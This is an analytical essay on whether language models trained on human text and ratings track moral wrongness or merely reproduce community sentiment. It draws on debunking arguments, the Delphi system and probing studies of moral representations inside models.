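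The weakest condition is that the verdicts usually match the truth. Imagine a program that classifies an act as wrong whenever the description contains the word "promise". If someone tests it on a hundred stories about broken promises, and the act is wrong in 95 of them, the program scores 95%. But it would also classify Ross's act as wrong when he breaks a promise to meet someone in order to prevent a serious accident. It scores well only because the test contains few stories in which breaking the promise isn't wrong.

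Robert Nozick's account of knowledge adds a condition about what would have happened if things had been different. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, call a belief sensitive if the person would not still have held it had it been false. For a verdict, the condition becomes:

a verdict that x is wrong is *sensitive* if and only if, had x not been wrong, the system would not have classified x as wrong by the same method.

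The program that looks for "promise" fails this condition, because it would still condemn Ted if he could prevent a serious accident by helping Belinda.

The words "by the same method" are there because of an example from Nozick. A grandmother sees that her grandson looks healthy and concludes that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. But she seems to know he is well, because she can see him. Nozick's solution was to ask only what she would have believed if he had been ill and she had looked at him.

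A model that judges the cow caption funny by examining the drawing is in a similar position. If the mugs had been ordinary-sized, the magazine might never have published the caption, and the model might have had to rely on a user's misleading description of the cartoon. That possibility doesn't count against its actual verdict, because the test is how the model would judge the redrawn cartoon if it examined that drawing too.

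In *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, Korman and Locke (2023) consider sensitivity unimportant for knowledge and report that nearly all of their colleagues agree. Sensitivity is still useful for testing AI models, because we can change the cartoon and ask the model again to see whether its judgement changes, whereas we can't rerun the grandmother's afternoon with an ill grandson.

### Why a test has to change the facts

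Two acts can't differ in wrongness alone. Philosophers express this by saying that the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral. So a test of the verdict on Ted can't remove the wrongness of his act and leave everything else as it was, though that would be ideal. It can change whether Ted acts wrongly only by changing something the wrongness depends on, for instance by having Ed release him from the promise.

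Clarke-Doane and Baras use supervenience to separate two kinds of moral truth. That Hitler was wicked is a contingent truth, since he could have lived differently. A basic moral truth links non-moral features to a moral one:

for all x, if x has the non-moral features F, then x is wrong.

If F is a complete description of a wrong act, supervenience makes it a necessary truth that any act fitting F is wrong. It is then unclear what it means to ask what a system would have said if that principle had been false. On the standard account of such conditionals, if something impossible had been the case, anything would have been, so every belief in a necessary truth is trivially sensitive. If it is a necessary truth that torturing people for pleasure is wrong, a program that prints this sentence because someone typed it in passes the sensitivity test as easily as a moral philosopher does.

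One could still object that if torture for pleasure had been permissible, impossible as that is, people would presumably still have condemned it, so their belief looks insensitive after all. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that the same is true of our basic beliefs about other subjects, such as how conscious experience depends on physical facts. A condition this strict would therefore undermine many beliefs outside ethics too.

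Verdicts about particular acts are easier to test. If Ted's act had not been wrong, that would most likely be because the facts were different, not because morality was. So a model that changes its verdict when Ed releases Ted is responding correctly, provided the release really does make the act permissible. The person testing the model has to decide for herself which facts are morally relevant, and if she is wrong, a model can pass her test by sharing her mistake.

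### Safety

A model might answer correctly about Ted and about every variation of his case, but reverse its answers when someone rephrases the question. The condition of *safety* rules this out:

a verdict is *safe* if and only if the system could not easily have given a false verdict, by the same method, on this question or on one similar enough.

Clarke-Doane and Baras explain the clause about similar questions with an example about tips. Someone calculates tips by generally unreliable rules that happen to give the right answer, $2.00, for 20% of $9.98. The rules give that answer every time, so she could not easily have been wrong about this bill. Her belief is still unsafe, because the same rules would have given her wrong answers for similar bills. Likewise, a model may memorise the standard answer about Ted and Ed from philosophy texts but fail on the same dilemma about two bakers.

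A verdict can also be unsafe because the system could easily have given the opposite one. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its denial. Someone who learns she has taken it has reason to doubt her belief, even though she has learned nothing about whether the claim is true. A chatbot is in much the same position if it chooses its words partly at random and calls the same act wrong in six conversations out of ten and permissible in the other four.

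Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that they have no helpful account of which cases are similar enough, and that there is no settled way to distinguish one method from another. This matters in practice because a model's method with Ted could be described as "answering moral questions", "answering questions about promises" or "completing stories about harvests", and its error rate may be different for each. Anyone who claims that the model's verdicts are safe has to specify the range of cases.

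### Explanation

Suppose a company places advertisements beside its chatbot's answers. Advertisers don't want to appear next to anything that condones torture, so engineers set the chatbot to answer "wrong" when asked whether it is permissible to torture people for pleasure. The advertisers won't change their minds, so the chatbot could not easily have answered differently. The answer is also correct, and if it is a necessary truth that such torture is wrong, the answer is trivially sensitive, because there is no possible case in which it is false. But it still seems to be correct by luck, because the company chose it to protect sales.

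Korman and Locke think that justification in cases like this depends on an explanatory connection between belief and fact. They argue that if we learned that moral facts play no part in explaining our moral beliefs, we would no longer be justified in holding those beliefs. They think the belief in the pill case is undermined for the same reason, because nothing connects it to the truth in the right way.

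Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a rival principle, Modal Security. Under this principle, evidence that doesn't show a belief to be false can undermine it only by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. Korman and Locke respond by asking what reason anyone has to think that moral beliefs are safe. Their example is Dan, who believes that he ought to meet Dustin for lunch because he promised to. To show that Dan could not easily have been mistaken, we have to assume that promises create obligations, which is itself a moral belief. Anything that undermines Dan's moral beliefs in general also undermines this assumption, and with it his reason to think that the others are safe. An engineer trying to show that a model's moral verdicts are safe has the same problem, since she also has to start from some moral beliefs.

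A modest condition for tracking wrongness is that something explains why a system's verdicts and the truth go together. Requiring wrongness itself to cause the verdicts would be too demanding, because many non-naturalists hold that wrongness causes nothing and would then have to conclude that nobody tracks it. The system doesn't have to know the explanation. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can do so without being conscious of the cues they use. Sorting of this kind could be enough for tracking a value. *Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* (2018), which uses the chick example, argues that it is probably not enough for perceiving one, because that also requires responding in a certain way.

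### Value, sentiment, text and verdict

For a language model, the obvious route from a value to a verdict passes through people. With V for whether the thing has the value, S for what the community feels about it, T for the texts and ratings used in training, and M for the model's verdict, the route is:

V → S → T → M

Each arrow means that the item on its left helps explain the item on its right. Ted's act is wrong (V), people disapprove of such acts (S), they write that promises matter and favour answers that agree (T), and the model answers that Ted should help Ed (M). If wrongness causes nothing, the arrow from V to S stands for the influence of the ordinary facts that wrongness depends on.

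*Pure reproduction* is the case in which M is independent of V once S is known:

P(M | S, V) = P(M | S)

If a model reproduces a community's sentiment, then for someone who already knows how the community feels about an act, learning whether the act is really wrong would not help further in predicting the model's answer. Statisticians say in such cases that S (the sentiment) "screens off" V (the value) from M (the model's answer). Using this to define the reproduction of sentiment extends their idea.

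A model that only reproduces its community's judgements can still be right most of the time. A radio announcer who reads out the temperature from a weather station is usually right, even if she has not been outside all day. Her reports depend on the temperature because the station's readings do, and they are wrong when those readings are wrong. Similarly, the model tracks wrongness indirectly, and only as well as its community does.

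Testing whether a model does more requires cases that are alike in S but differ in V. Suppose people condemn two acts equally strongly, but only one of them is wrong. A model that only reproduces sentiment will treat both acts alike. If a model regularly condemns only the wrong act in such pairs, it must be getting information about wrongness from something other than sentiment, such as the details of the case.

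But S has to include how strongly people feel and how many of them agree. If 95% of people condemn one act and 55% condemn another, the majority verdict is the same, but a model that reproduces the level of agreement will treat the two acts differently. If acts that nearly everyone condemns are also more often wrong, the model's judgements will seem to contain information about wrongness that the community's opinions don't.

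On the simple dispositional theory, V can't vary once S records how people would feel under suitable conditions, so no such pairs exist and the equation is trivially true.

### One hundred and one judges

Suppose 101 people judge whether various acts are wrong. Each person is right with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are, which happens about 98% of the time:

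P(majority right) = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Now add a shared bias. On a fifth of the cases, something they have in common, such as a prejudice against outsiders, lowers each person's chance of being right to 0.4. Their errors are otherwise still independent. The same arithmetic now works against them, and the majority is right only about 2% of the time on those cases. Over all the cases, the majority's accuracy is:

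0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.79

The average person's accuracy is:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

A model that perfectly copies the majority will therefore score 79% and beat the average person by 23 percentage points, even though it has no information about wrongness beyond the majority's judgements. So beating individuals is not evidence that a model tracks wrongness better than the majority does.

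Compare a second model that copies the majority on the ordinary cases but is right 60% of the time on the biased ones:

| Judge | Ordinary cases (four-fifths) | Biased cases (one-fifth) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Majority, or a perfect copy of it | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| Second model | 98% | 60% | 90% |

The second model is the better judge. But if the testers treat the majority's verdicts as correct, the copy will score 100% and the second model only about 88%, assuming its errors on the biased cases are unrelated to the majority's. To see that the second model is better, the testers would need another way to find out where the majority errs.

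### The Darwinian dilemma

The example took for granted that people are usually right. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain why people would be. She argues against realism in the strict sense, about all value and not just morality. Her argument applies to naturalists who think that goodness would be the same natural property whatever we valued. It doesn't apply to dispositional theories, even those that fix the standard to our actual responses, because in these theories our attitudes still set the standard.

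Her premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what we value. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to approach would run off cliffs, and one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would kill its offspring. People nearly everywhere judge that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some inclination to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

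Street thinks this influence was indirect. Selection shaped our unreflective tendencies, which shaped our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that killing another male's offspring was called for, and our considered judgements would probably be different too. She stresses that such claims are speculative. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses that she and Richard Joyce, another prominent debunker, rely on.

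If the premise is true, realists have to say how selection relates to the independent truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then forming values under the influence of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by chance. Since there are so many possible sets of values, most of our evaluative judgements would probably be false.

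A realist may object that we can redirect our values by reflecting on them, and that reflection has changed them a great deal over the centuries. Street agrees that it has, but she points out that we can only assess some evaluative judgements by relying on others. If selection contaminated all our evaluative judgements, it also contaminated the ones we use to correct the rest.

Realists might instead say that evolution shaped our judgements to track evaluative truths, because recognising those truths helped our ancestors to survive. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival is the *adaptive link account*, on which evaluative judgements helped our ancestors by connecting circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and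 therefore left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true.

Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account to the tracking account. It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent evaluative truths. It is clearer, because the tracking account has to say why noticing a non-natural moral truth would help an animal survive, which is much more obscure than why noticing a predator would. It also explains more. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which selection could easily have favoured. Realists who think this tendency is mistaken can't say that we have it because we perceived a truth. The tracking account also does little to explain why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

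Antirealists avoid the dilemma by holding that evaluative truth depends on our attitudes, for instance on which of them would survive scrutiny in light of the others. Selection gave us many of those attitudes, so on this view it is no coincidence that much of what selection led us to value is valuable. Individuals can still make mistakes, since a prejudice may not survive that scrutiny.

### Replies to the dilemma

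Naturalists can reply that if goodness is an ordinary natural property, evolution could have equipped us to detect it, just as it equipped us to detect fires and cliffs. Street thinks realists would still have to explain how we came to be right about which natural property goodness is.

Others argue that pain is bad by its very nature, so evolution, by making us feel pain, seems to have made us aware of a real value. Street replies that this depends on what pain is. If a sensation can be pain even for someone who enjoys it, it is doubtful that the sensation gives him any reason to stop it. If a sensation is pain only when the creature having it feels that the sensation should stop, its badness depends on that attitude, which realists were trying to avoid.

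In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. T. M. Scanlon's version of realism does not rely on a tracking relation. *Reason monolithism* (2023) accepts that this avoids the dilemma as Street stated it, but argues that Scanlon faces another version.

Most discussion has focused on replies that posit a third factor, which explains why two things are correlated when neither explains the other. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the real challenge is to explain the correlation between our normative beliefs and independent truths, and suggests an evolutionary explanation. Selection pushed us towards beliefs that promote survival, and survival is at least somewhat good. Beliefs that favour what promotes survival will therefore often be true, even though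 their truth played no part in their selection.

Erik Wielenberg's third factor is a set of mental faculties, such as reason. According to *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, an article on the religious website Moral Apologetics, he argues that these faculties evolved because they were useful, and that if rights exist, any creature with certain faculties has them. The same faculties lead us to believe that we have rights. So if rights exist, any creature that can believe it has them does have them.

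Both replies assume a moral claim, either that survival is good or that anyone with certain faculties has rights. Critics say that realists aren't entitled to assume such things when the reliability of moral belief is in question. Realists can answer that we also have to rely on eyesight to check eyesight. But Korman and Locke's point about Dan applies here too. If the debunking argument undermines our moral beliefs, it also undermines the claim that survival is good. The third-factor replies show how moral beliefs could be reliable if we already have the basic ones roughly right, so they give little reassurance to someone who doubts that we do.

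Clarke-Doane and Baras don't think realists need a third factor. Debunkers often say that evolution was bound to give us some of our moral beliefs. If so, we could not easily have held different ones. Basic moral truths could not have been different either, so the evolutionary story gives no reason to think those beliefs could easily have been false.

### Does the argument apply to a system trained on human text?

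Street thinks natural selection is only one example, and that a similar dilemma arises for any causal influence on evaluative judgements that meets two conditions. The influence must be extensive enough that most of the judgements would be suspect if it were distorting, and some other explanation must be better than the claim that the influence tracked the truth. Applying these conditions to the training of language models extends her argument.

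Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, object that in sweeping debunking arguments, the factor cited either is not a main basis for the moral beliefs or does not make them unjustified. When the factor is a language model's training, only the second objection is available, because nearly everything the model outputs about right and wrong comes from that training.

Facts about training don't settle whether the second condition is also met. A model classifies breaking promises as wrong because people did so in its training texts and its raters preferred such answers, an explanation that leaves out whether breaking promises is wrong. One can explain its answer that Paris is the capital of France in the same way, yet that answer is no accident, since people wrote it because Paris is the capital. To debunk the model's moral verdicts, one has to show that wrongness plays no comparable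 role in explaining what people feel and write, which is Street's original claim about people.

So if Street is right about people, and moral realism is true, the model has inherited judgements that mostly fail to track moral truths. If she is wrong, the model may be able to reach the truth by learning from people. Learning from human text is not in itself a reason to trust the model less than the people who wrote the text. A reason to trust it less would have to come from the later steps, where texts may misrepresent what people feel or raters may reward flattery.

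Clarke-Doane and Baras can reply to Street that evolution was bound to give us certain beliefs. This reply is weaker for models, because a company could easily have chosen different texts or given its raters different instructions. Almost any large body of human writing would probably teach a model that torturing people for pleasure is wrong, so the reply still seems to work for that verdict, but not for a verdict on euthanasia that depends on which raters the company hired.

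The third-factor replies also change when applied to AI. Enoch's could become the claim that training favours answers people find helpful and harmless, and that being helpful and harmless is usually good. This again assumes a moral claim, though not a very controversial one. Wielenberg's reply applies only indirectly. The faculties he appeals to explain why a person's belief in her own rights would be true, but when a model's output includes the claim that people have rights, the relevant faculties belong to the people who wrote its training text.

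Antirealism gives models less protection against wholesale error than it gives humans. If human attitudes set the standard, human judgements as a whole can't be entirely unrelated to it. A model's judgements don't help set that standard, so they can be completely wrong if the model misrepresents those attitudes.

A model might also have learned to detect wrongness as a by-product of learning to predict text, as models learned to translate. Street considers a similar suggestion about evolution, that our grasp of evaluative truth is a by-product of some other useful capacity. She objects that one then has to explain why this capacity happens to lead to the truth. Translation can be explained because texts contain the same content in several languages, so a network that can translate predicts them better. Detecting wrongness would improve a network's predictions where writers are mostly right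 about what is wrong. But on the biased fifth of cases in the example above, a network that gave the true verdict would predict the majority's writing worse than one that reproduced the majority's prejudice, so training would adjust its weights towards the prejudice.

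## What training passes on to a model

When a model learns about right and wrong from people, information can be lost at two steps in the route from a value to a verdict, V → S → T → M. People may leave something out when they turn their feelings into training material, and the network may not learn everything the material contains. The material may be ordinary text, verdicts that people attach to descriptions of acts, ratings of a model's answers, or written principles.

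### Ordinary text

People don't write down everything they feel. Hardly anyone posts online that it is wrong to push a stranger off a railway platform, because nobody needs to be told, but a quarrel about a wedding invitation can attract hundreds of comments. If a whole neighbourhood quietly disapproves of Ted and one contrarian defends him on a forum, the training text contains only the defence.

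Text preserves a great deal about circumstances, since novels, court reports and advice columns describe who promised what to whom, who got hurt and how everyone reacted. Pretraining also preserves disagreement better than one might expect, because a network that averaged an abolitionist's pamphlet and a slave-owner's letter would predict both badly. A base model can therefore continue either document in keeping with its writer's views. Averaging becomes a bigger problem in the later stages of training, when engineers want one answer to each question.

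### Delphi

The best-known attempt to train a model directly on moral verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. "Killing a bear" was wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" was okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" was wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the system, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account of its results and failures.

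The training material, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. The team assembled it from four existing datasets, for which online workers had judged short descriptions of acts. Where the datasets report the workers' demographics, the workers were mainly educated, white and American. People made only some of the 1.7 million judgements, and software generated the rest from those. For example, it used a worker's rule that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to generate the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind".

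Delphi scored 92.8% on examples that the team had kept out of training. The 2021 paper describes this as predicting "the correct judgment", while the 2025 paper more accurately describes it as matching the crowdworkers' labels. The figure appears to come from a check in which three crowdworkers looked at each of 1,000 answers and the majority decided whether it was plausible. Crowdworkers therefore supplied both the training material and the reference standard, so a prejudice that the two groups shared would not have lowered the score.

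Delphi did more than memorise. The team wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple ones. Whenever a detail made participants' judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it moved by the right amount. This is good evidence that Delphi had learned which circumstances matter to people, but it doesn't show whether they ought to matter.

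Jiang and colleagues also compared Delphi with general language models of the time. GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%, and they concluded that such models had only a limited moral sense. But GPT-3 scored 82.8% when the prompt included some example verdicts. A few examples can hardly teach a model morality, so GPT-3 probably scored low without them largely because the prompt didn't show what kind of answer the test required.

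### How Delphi failed

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also classified spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers admitting that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

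In some of these failures, Delphi didn't even reproduce the views of the crowdworkers whose judgements it was trained on, let alone track wrongness. Jiang and colleagues give the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of where Delphi could make mistakes that people rarely make. Almost none of the crowdworkers would have approved of this. Delphi had probably learned that creating jobs is good and gave this too much weight in a sentence unlike any in its training data.

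Some of Delphi's other failures may have come from the community. The team combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with about 6% of those about groups such as the poor, the homeless and the rich. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2% overall. Some of the original errors may therefore have been descriptions of the world as it is, where poor people often can't exercise their rights. The team thinks the remaining errors, such as those about homeless people and North Koreans, probably reflect prejudices in the data.

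### Describing opinion and giving verdicts

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a system like Delphi can at best mimic the people who supplied its data, at the time when they supplied it. Their argument starts from the way such systems learn. Training looks for the model that makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

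− Σ log p(judgement | situation)

Training minimises a loss summed over all the labelled examples. Suppose 70% of workers label an act wrong and 30% label it permissible. The loss from these labels is smallest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7, so a perfectly trained model would give the same result as a poll of the workers. The probabilities preserve the size of the minority, but a user who receives only the most probable verdict won't learn that 30% disagreed. The labels don't include the workers' reasons.

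Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive, in that it predicts people's moral judgements without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues deny that it can be merely descriptive, and accuse the project of collecting people's opinions and then presenting the average as a moral verdict. A survey result might be that 70% of people think an act is wrong, whereas Delphi's output was simply "it's wrong", which tells the user how to regard the act.

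They also point out that many of the labels weren't moral judgements. Delphi classified drinking soy milk when allergic to soy as bad, and it answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee while pregnant and to drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first of these two answers is medical advice and the second is a religious rule. A model can't recover that difference from the labels alone, because they are all of the same kind.

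Talat and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that averaging moral opinions is a category error. When people at a contest guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think this worked because an ox has one weight that anyone can check, whereas morality has no single answer that observation could verify. They add that communities form their ethics through debate, which a model's verdict cuts short.

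But Talat and colleagues also hold that discrimination against Roma people is unethical even where most people favour it. If a majority can be wrong about this, majorities can be more or less accurate about morals, and averaging judgements could sometimes help, as it did with the 101 judges. The Roma example is a better objection than the comparison with the ox, because averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that a whole population shares.

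### Ratings and written principles

Today's chatbots learn much of their manner of answering from preference training, in which raters compare whole answers. A common method gives every answer a score r, chosen so that the scores predict which of two answers, A and B, a rater will prefer:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 60% of raters prefer the answer that condemns Ted, its score has to be about 0.4 higher than the other's. That difference is the same whether every rater was nearly indifferent or 60% were certain of one answer and 40% of the other. Further training then makes the model favour high-scoring answers. Unless engineers limit this effect, a model could end up condemning Ted in nearly every conversation because 60% of raters preferred that answer.

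Ratings also apply to the whole answer, including its verdict. A rater may choose the answer that condemns Ted because it is kinder to Ed, better organised or less preachy, and her choice will still count in favour of the verdict. She may also choose an answer because it agrees with how she behaved last summer. In terms of the fitting-attitude theory, she has a reason to prefer the answer, but it is the wrong kind of reason for thinking the verdict correct.

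Written principles are meant to correct such distortions. Jiang and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements about cases. By 1971 he thought ethics had to "work from both ends", using judgements about cases as well as principles of justice that could overrule widely held beliefs.

To test this, the team built a version of Delphi with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Given "mass genocide for greater good", the program paraphrases it and splits it into parts. Delphi judges each part and paraphrase, rating "achieve a greater good" positive and "mass genocide" negative. The program also applies Gert's rules, identifies which of these judgements conflict, and picks the verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts, which here is negative. This version did 3.7 percentage points better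 than the original Delphi on difficult queries from the public website, but 2 points worse on the Norm Bank.

Written principles let their authors include what they think is important even where most raters would ignore it, and people can read and dispute them. But a principle doesn't fully determine how it should be applied. When a man kills a bear to save his child, for example, "do not kill" conflicts with the duty to save a life. A model usually has to decide which matters more using what it learned from text and ratings, so prejudices from those sources can return when it applies a principle meant to exclude them. The principles may also be wrong, since they too come from people.

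### Whether a learner can get past its labels

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, is more hopeful about what a machine could learn. He asks how a system might learn to reliably detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately, and he compares this to learning language. Engineers once programmed grammar into their systems, but later systems learned much of it just by predicting large amounts of text. They came to represent grammar because it helped them predict, although nobody had labelled the nouns and verbs.

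Railton thinks infants learn about people in a similar way. A baby depends on the adults around her, so it helps her to predict them well. By nine months, infants can tell what someone is trying to do from how he behaves. Later they understand that other people can want things they don't want themselves, and then that other people can have false beliefs. An infant who only noticed movements and facial expressions would predict people much less well than one who represented the goals and beliefs behind them.

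Many moral verdicts depend on these hidden facts. Whether Ted acted badly may depend on what he promised, whether he knew that Ed was relying on him, and how much Ed lost. If a system learned to represent such facts because they improved its predictions, it would be responding to features that can make an act harmful or unfair, rather than to surface cues such as the word "promise". Railton suggests that machines might learn to do this through general-purpose learning, and that people may acquire their moral intuitions in a similar way. He doesn't think the system would need feelings, because it could model what others want and give their goals weight in its decisions.

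A system can learn from prediction that Ed will suffer without learning that his suffering counts against Ted's plan, and the second lesson is the difficult one. A con man, for example, needs to understand very well what his victims believe and fear, but that understanding doesn't make him any more honest. A language model would have to learn what weight to give Ed's suffering largely from what people wrote and how they rated its answers. If those people were wrong, a model that learned well would learn their mistakes too, so its skill would be no reason to trust its judgements.

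Suppose a training set contains 1,000 acts that hurt someone. In 900 of them the victim is a local, and raters label all of these acts as wrong. In the other 100 the victim is an outsider, and raters label 60 of the acts as permissible and 40 as wrong. The rule "hurting people is wrong" matches 940 of the labels, and the rule "hurting people is wrong unless they are outsiders" matches 960. A crude learner might adopt the first rule because it is simpler, but a better one will learn the exception, which makes it more prejudiced as well as two percentage points more accurate at matching the labels.

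The comparison with language makes this problem easy to miss. If nearly all English speakers put the adjective before the noun, that order is correct, and a system that predicts their usage perfectly can't be wrong about English grammar. Morality is like this only if something like the simple dispositional theory is true, because on a realist view everyone could be wrong about what is right.

Railton could reply that moral labels are not the only feedback. A model also learns about harm from medical records, memoirs and letters by people who were hurt, including outsiders. He notes that children of three or four will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it harmful or unfair, so they aren't just learning to repeat what adults approve of. A model might similarly contain enough information to show that its raters' exception is arbitrary. It could then do better than its labels,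 but the training objective still favours the exception whenever the exception predicts the labels. To trust such a model, people would need evidence that it had not learned the exception.

### Probes and moral directions

Instead of only studying a model's answers, researchers can look for moral distinctions inside it. As a model processes a sentence, each layer represents the sentence as a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. A *linear probe* is a simple program that tries to read one piece of information from this list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above zero:

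w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b > 0

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. To build a probe for unfairness, a researcher collects sentences about unfairness and neutral ones, then adjusts the weights until the total is usually positive only for the sentences about unfairness. If the probe also works on new sentences, the information was in the activations in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving the activations in that direction raises the probe's total.

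Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six such probes, one for each category of moral concern in psychology's Moral Foundations Theory. The categories are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, the study used 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic. Another language model wrote most of the sentences. At its best layer, each probe classified all its test sentences correctly, though there were only 16 per probe.

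The study's main finding is that the six moral directions are partly aligned. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the average cosine between the moral directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For six non-moral distinctions, such as past versus present tense, the average was only 0.013, so those directions were almost perpendicular. The model therefore seems to represent the six moral concerns separately, but with something in common. Reblitz-Richardson got similar results for a larger model and for one with a different architecture, though all three came from the same laboratory and had learned from comparable text.

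The moral directions may share emotional charge rather than anything specifically moral, since a sentence about betrayal is usually more upsetting than a neutral sentence on the same topic. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this but did not run the control that would settle it, a comparison of emotional but non-moral sentences with neutral ones. If emotional charge is the explanation, the directions partly record how strongly people feel about a subject.

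Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The directions showed no sign of this, although with only six categories the statistical test could not have confirmed even a perfect grouping. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement reflects statistical patterns in how people write about these subjects. The same pair appeared in models with different architectures but comparable training text, which is indirect evidence for this conclusion. The explanation is still plausible, because people often write about both care and sanctity in terms of protecting something.

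These probes also separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not wrong acts from permissible ones. A probe for care could respond equally to a nurse who comforts a patient and a nurse who neglects him. Liga and colleagues warned of a similar confusion between a moral topic and a moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson's results show that the models register what kind of moral issue a sentence raises, but they don't establish whether the models register whether an act is wrong.

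### Changing the answers from inside

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, therefore tested whether moral directions affect a model's answers. They studied seven base models and a further-trained version of each. For each of five moral foundations, they calculated a direction by averaging a model's activations over descriptions of one kind of wrong, such as cruelty, and subtracting the average for other descriptions.

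When Yu and colleagues tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled, all seven base models already distinguished the five foundations. Some of the distinctions were weak. By one measure, the team counted a direction as successful if it ranked a post about its foundation above another post more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Still, the finding suggests that predicting text is enough to produce the distinctions.

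Further training made care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity stand out more in Mistral-7B, but it weakened all five distinctions in Qwen2.5-7B. The companies used different training procedures, so the moral concerns that a chatbot distinguishes most sharply depend partly on its developer's choices. These results don't show that any developer's choices brought a model closer to the moral truth.

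To test whether the directions influence answers, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to the model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. Adding the care direction made its answers express more concern for care, and subtracting it reduced that concern. The answers changed smoothly with the amount added or subtracted in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. Steering the model this way also shifted its answers about political ideology. The directions therefore help produce the answers, or at least researchers can use them to control the answers.

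Yu and colleagues distinguish having a structured moral framework from only mimicking moral language, and they take their results to favour the structured framework. But a model can have a stable, well-organised representation of morality and still only reproduce sentiment. A good pollster knows which voters care about fairness and which care about tradition. Her knowledge is organised and stable, and it affects her predictions, but she might have no idea which voters are right.

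A model that tracks wrongness needs to represent things like harm, promises and consent. So does a model that predicts what people will condemn, because people condemn acts that cause harm, break promises or lack consent. Finding these representations rules out the crudest kind of repetition, in which a model matches a question to a stock answer, but it doesn't show whether the model is tracking wrongness or predicting condemnation.

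Even a probe that perfectly separated "wrong" from "permissible" would not settle whether the model tracks wrongness itself, because people have to label the sentences used to train the probe. If those people share the raters' prejudice against outsiders, the probe may find a direction for "people like us condemn this".

### Whose sentiment a model reproduces

The people whose judgements train a model are not representative of humanity. Delphi correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, when many people there consider it unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues think Delphi mainly captured the moral outlook of part of the US population.

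The same worry applies to language models in general. Yu and colleagues cite research, some of it from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that training mainly on English text skews models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The skew may persist when people use the models in other languages, so a model writing fluent Hindi could still judge an Indian family's quarrel by American standards.

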